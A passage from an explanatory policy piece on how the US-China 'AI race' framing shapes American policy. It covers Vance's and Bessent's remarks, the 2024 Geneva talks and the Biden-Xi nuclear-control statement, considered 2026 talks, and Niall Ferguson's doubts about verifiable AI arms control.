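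The framing has probably done more to limit which policies officials will consider. Vice President JD Vance warned that if the United States paused to work on safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Officials who expect that result have little reason to ask whether China would agree to pause too. In spring 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders discussed international cooperation on a panel with two Chinese scientists, conservatives attacked him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Cooperation with a rival is easier to attack in this way than an audit requirement, so the framing may distort foreign policy on AI more than domestic law.

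### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a statement of principle, with no way to check whether either side kept to it.

By May 2026 the two countries were considering official talks on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Transformer cites. Bessent was to lead for the United States. He had called the contest "pass/fail versus China" and had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. His scepticism of cooperation might help him defend an agreement at home, but his view of standards would leave Beijing little to negotiate.

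The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* on 2 June that he saw "little sign" of an arms control agreement on AI. He describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. Arms control would be demanding because each country would have to verify what the other was doing with software that is easy to copy and hide. If the first payoff table is roughly right, more modest talks could still help. Each government could tell the other how it tests new systems and warn it about accidents, which would give both better grounds for guessing whether the other was rushing. If the gains from being the only one to rush are as large as some American officials believe, such exchanges would achieve little without verification.
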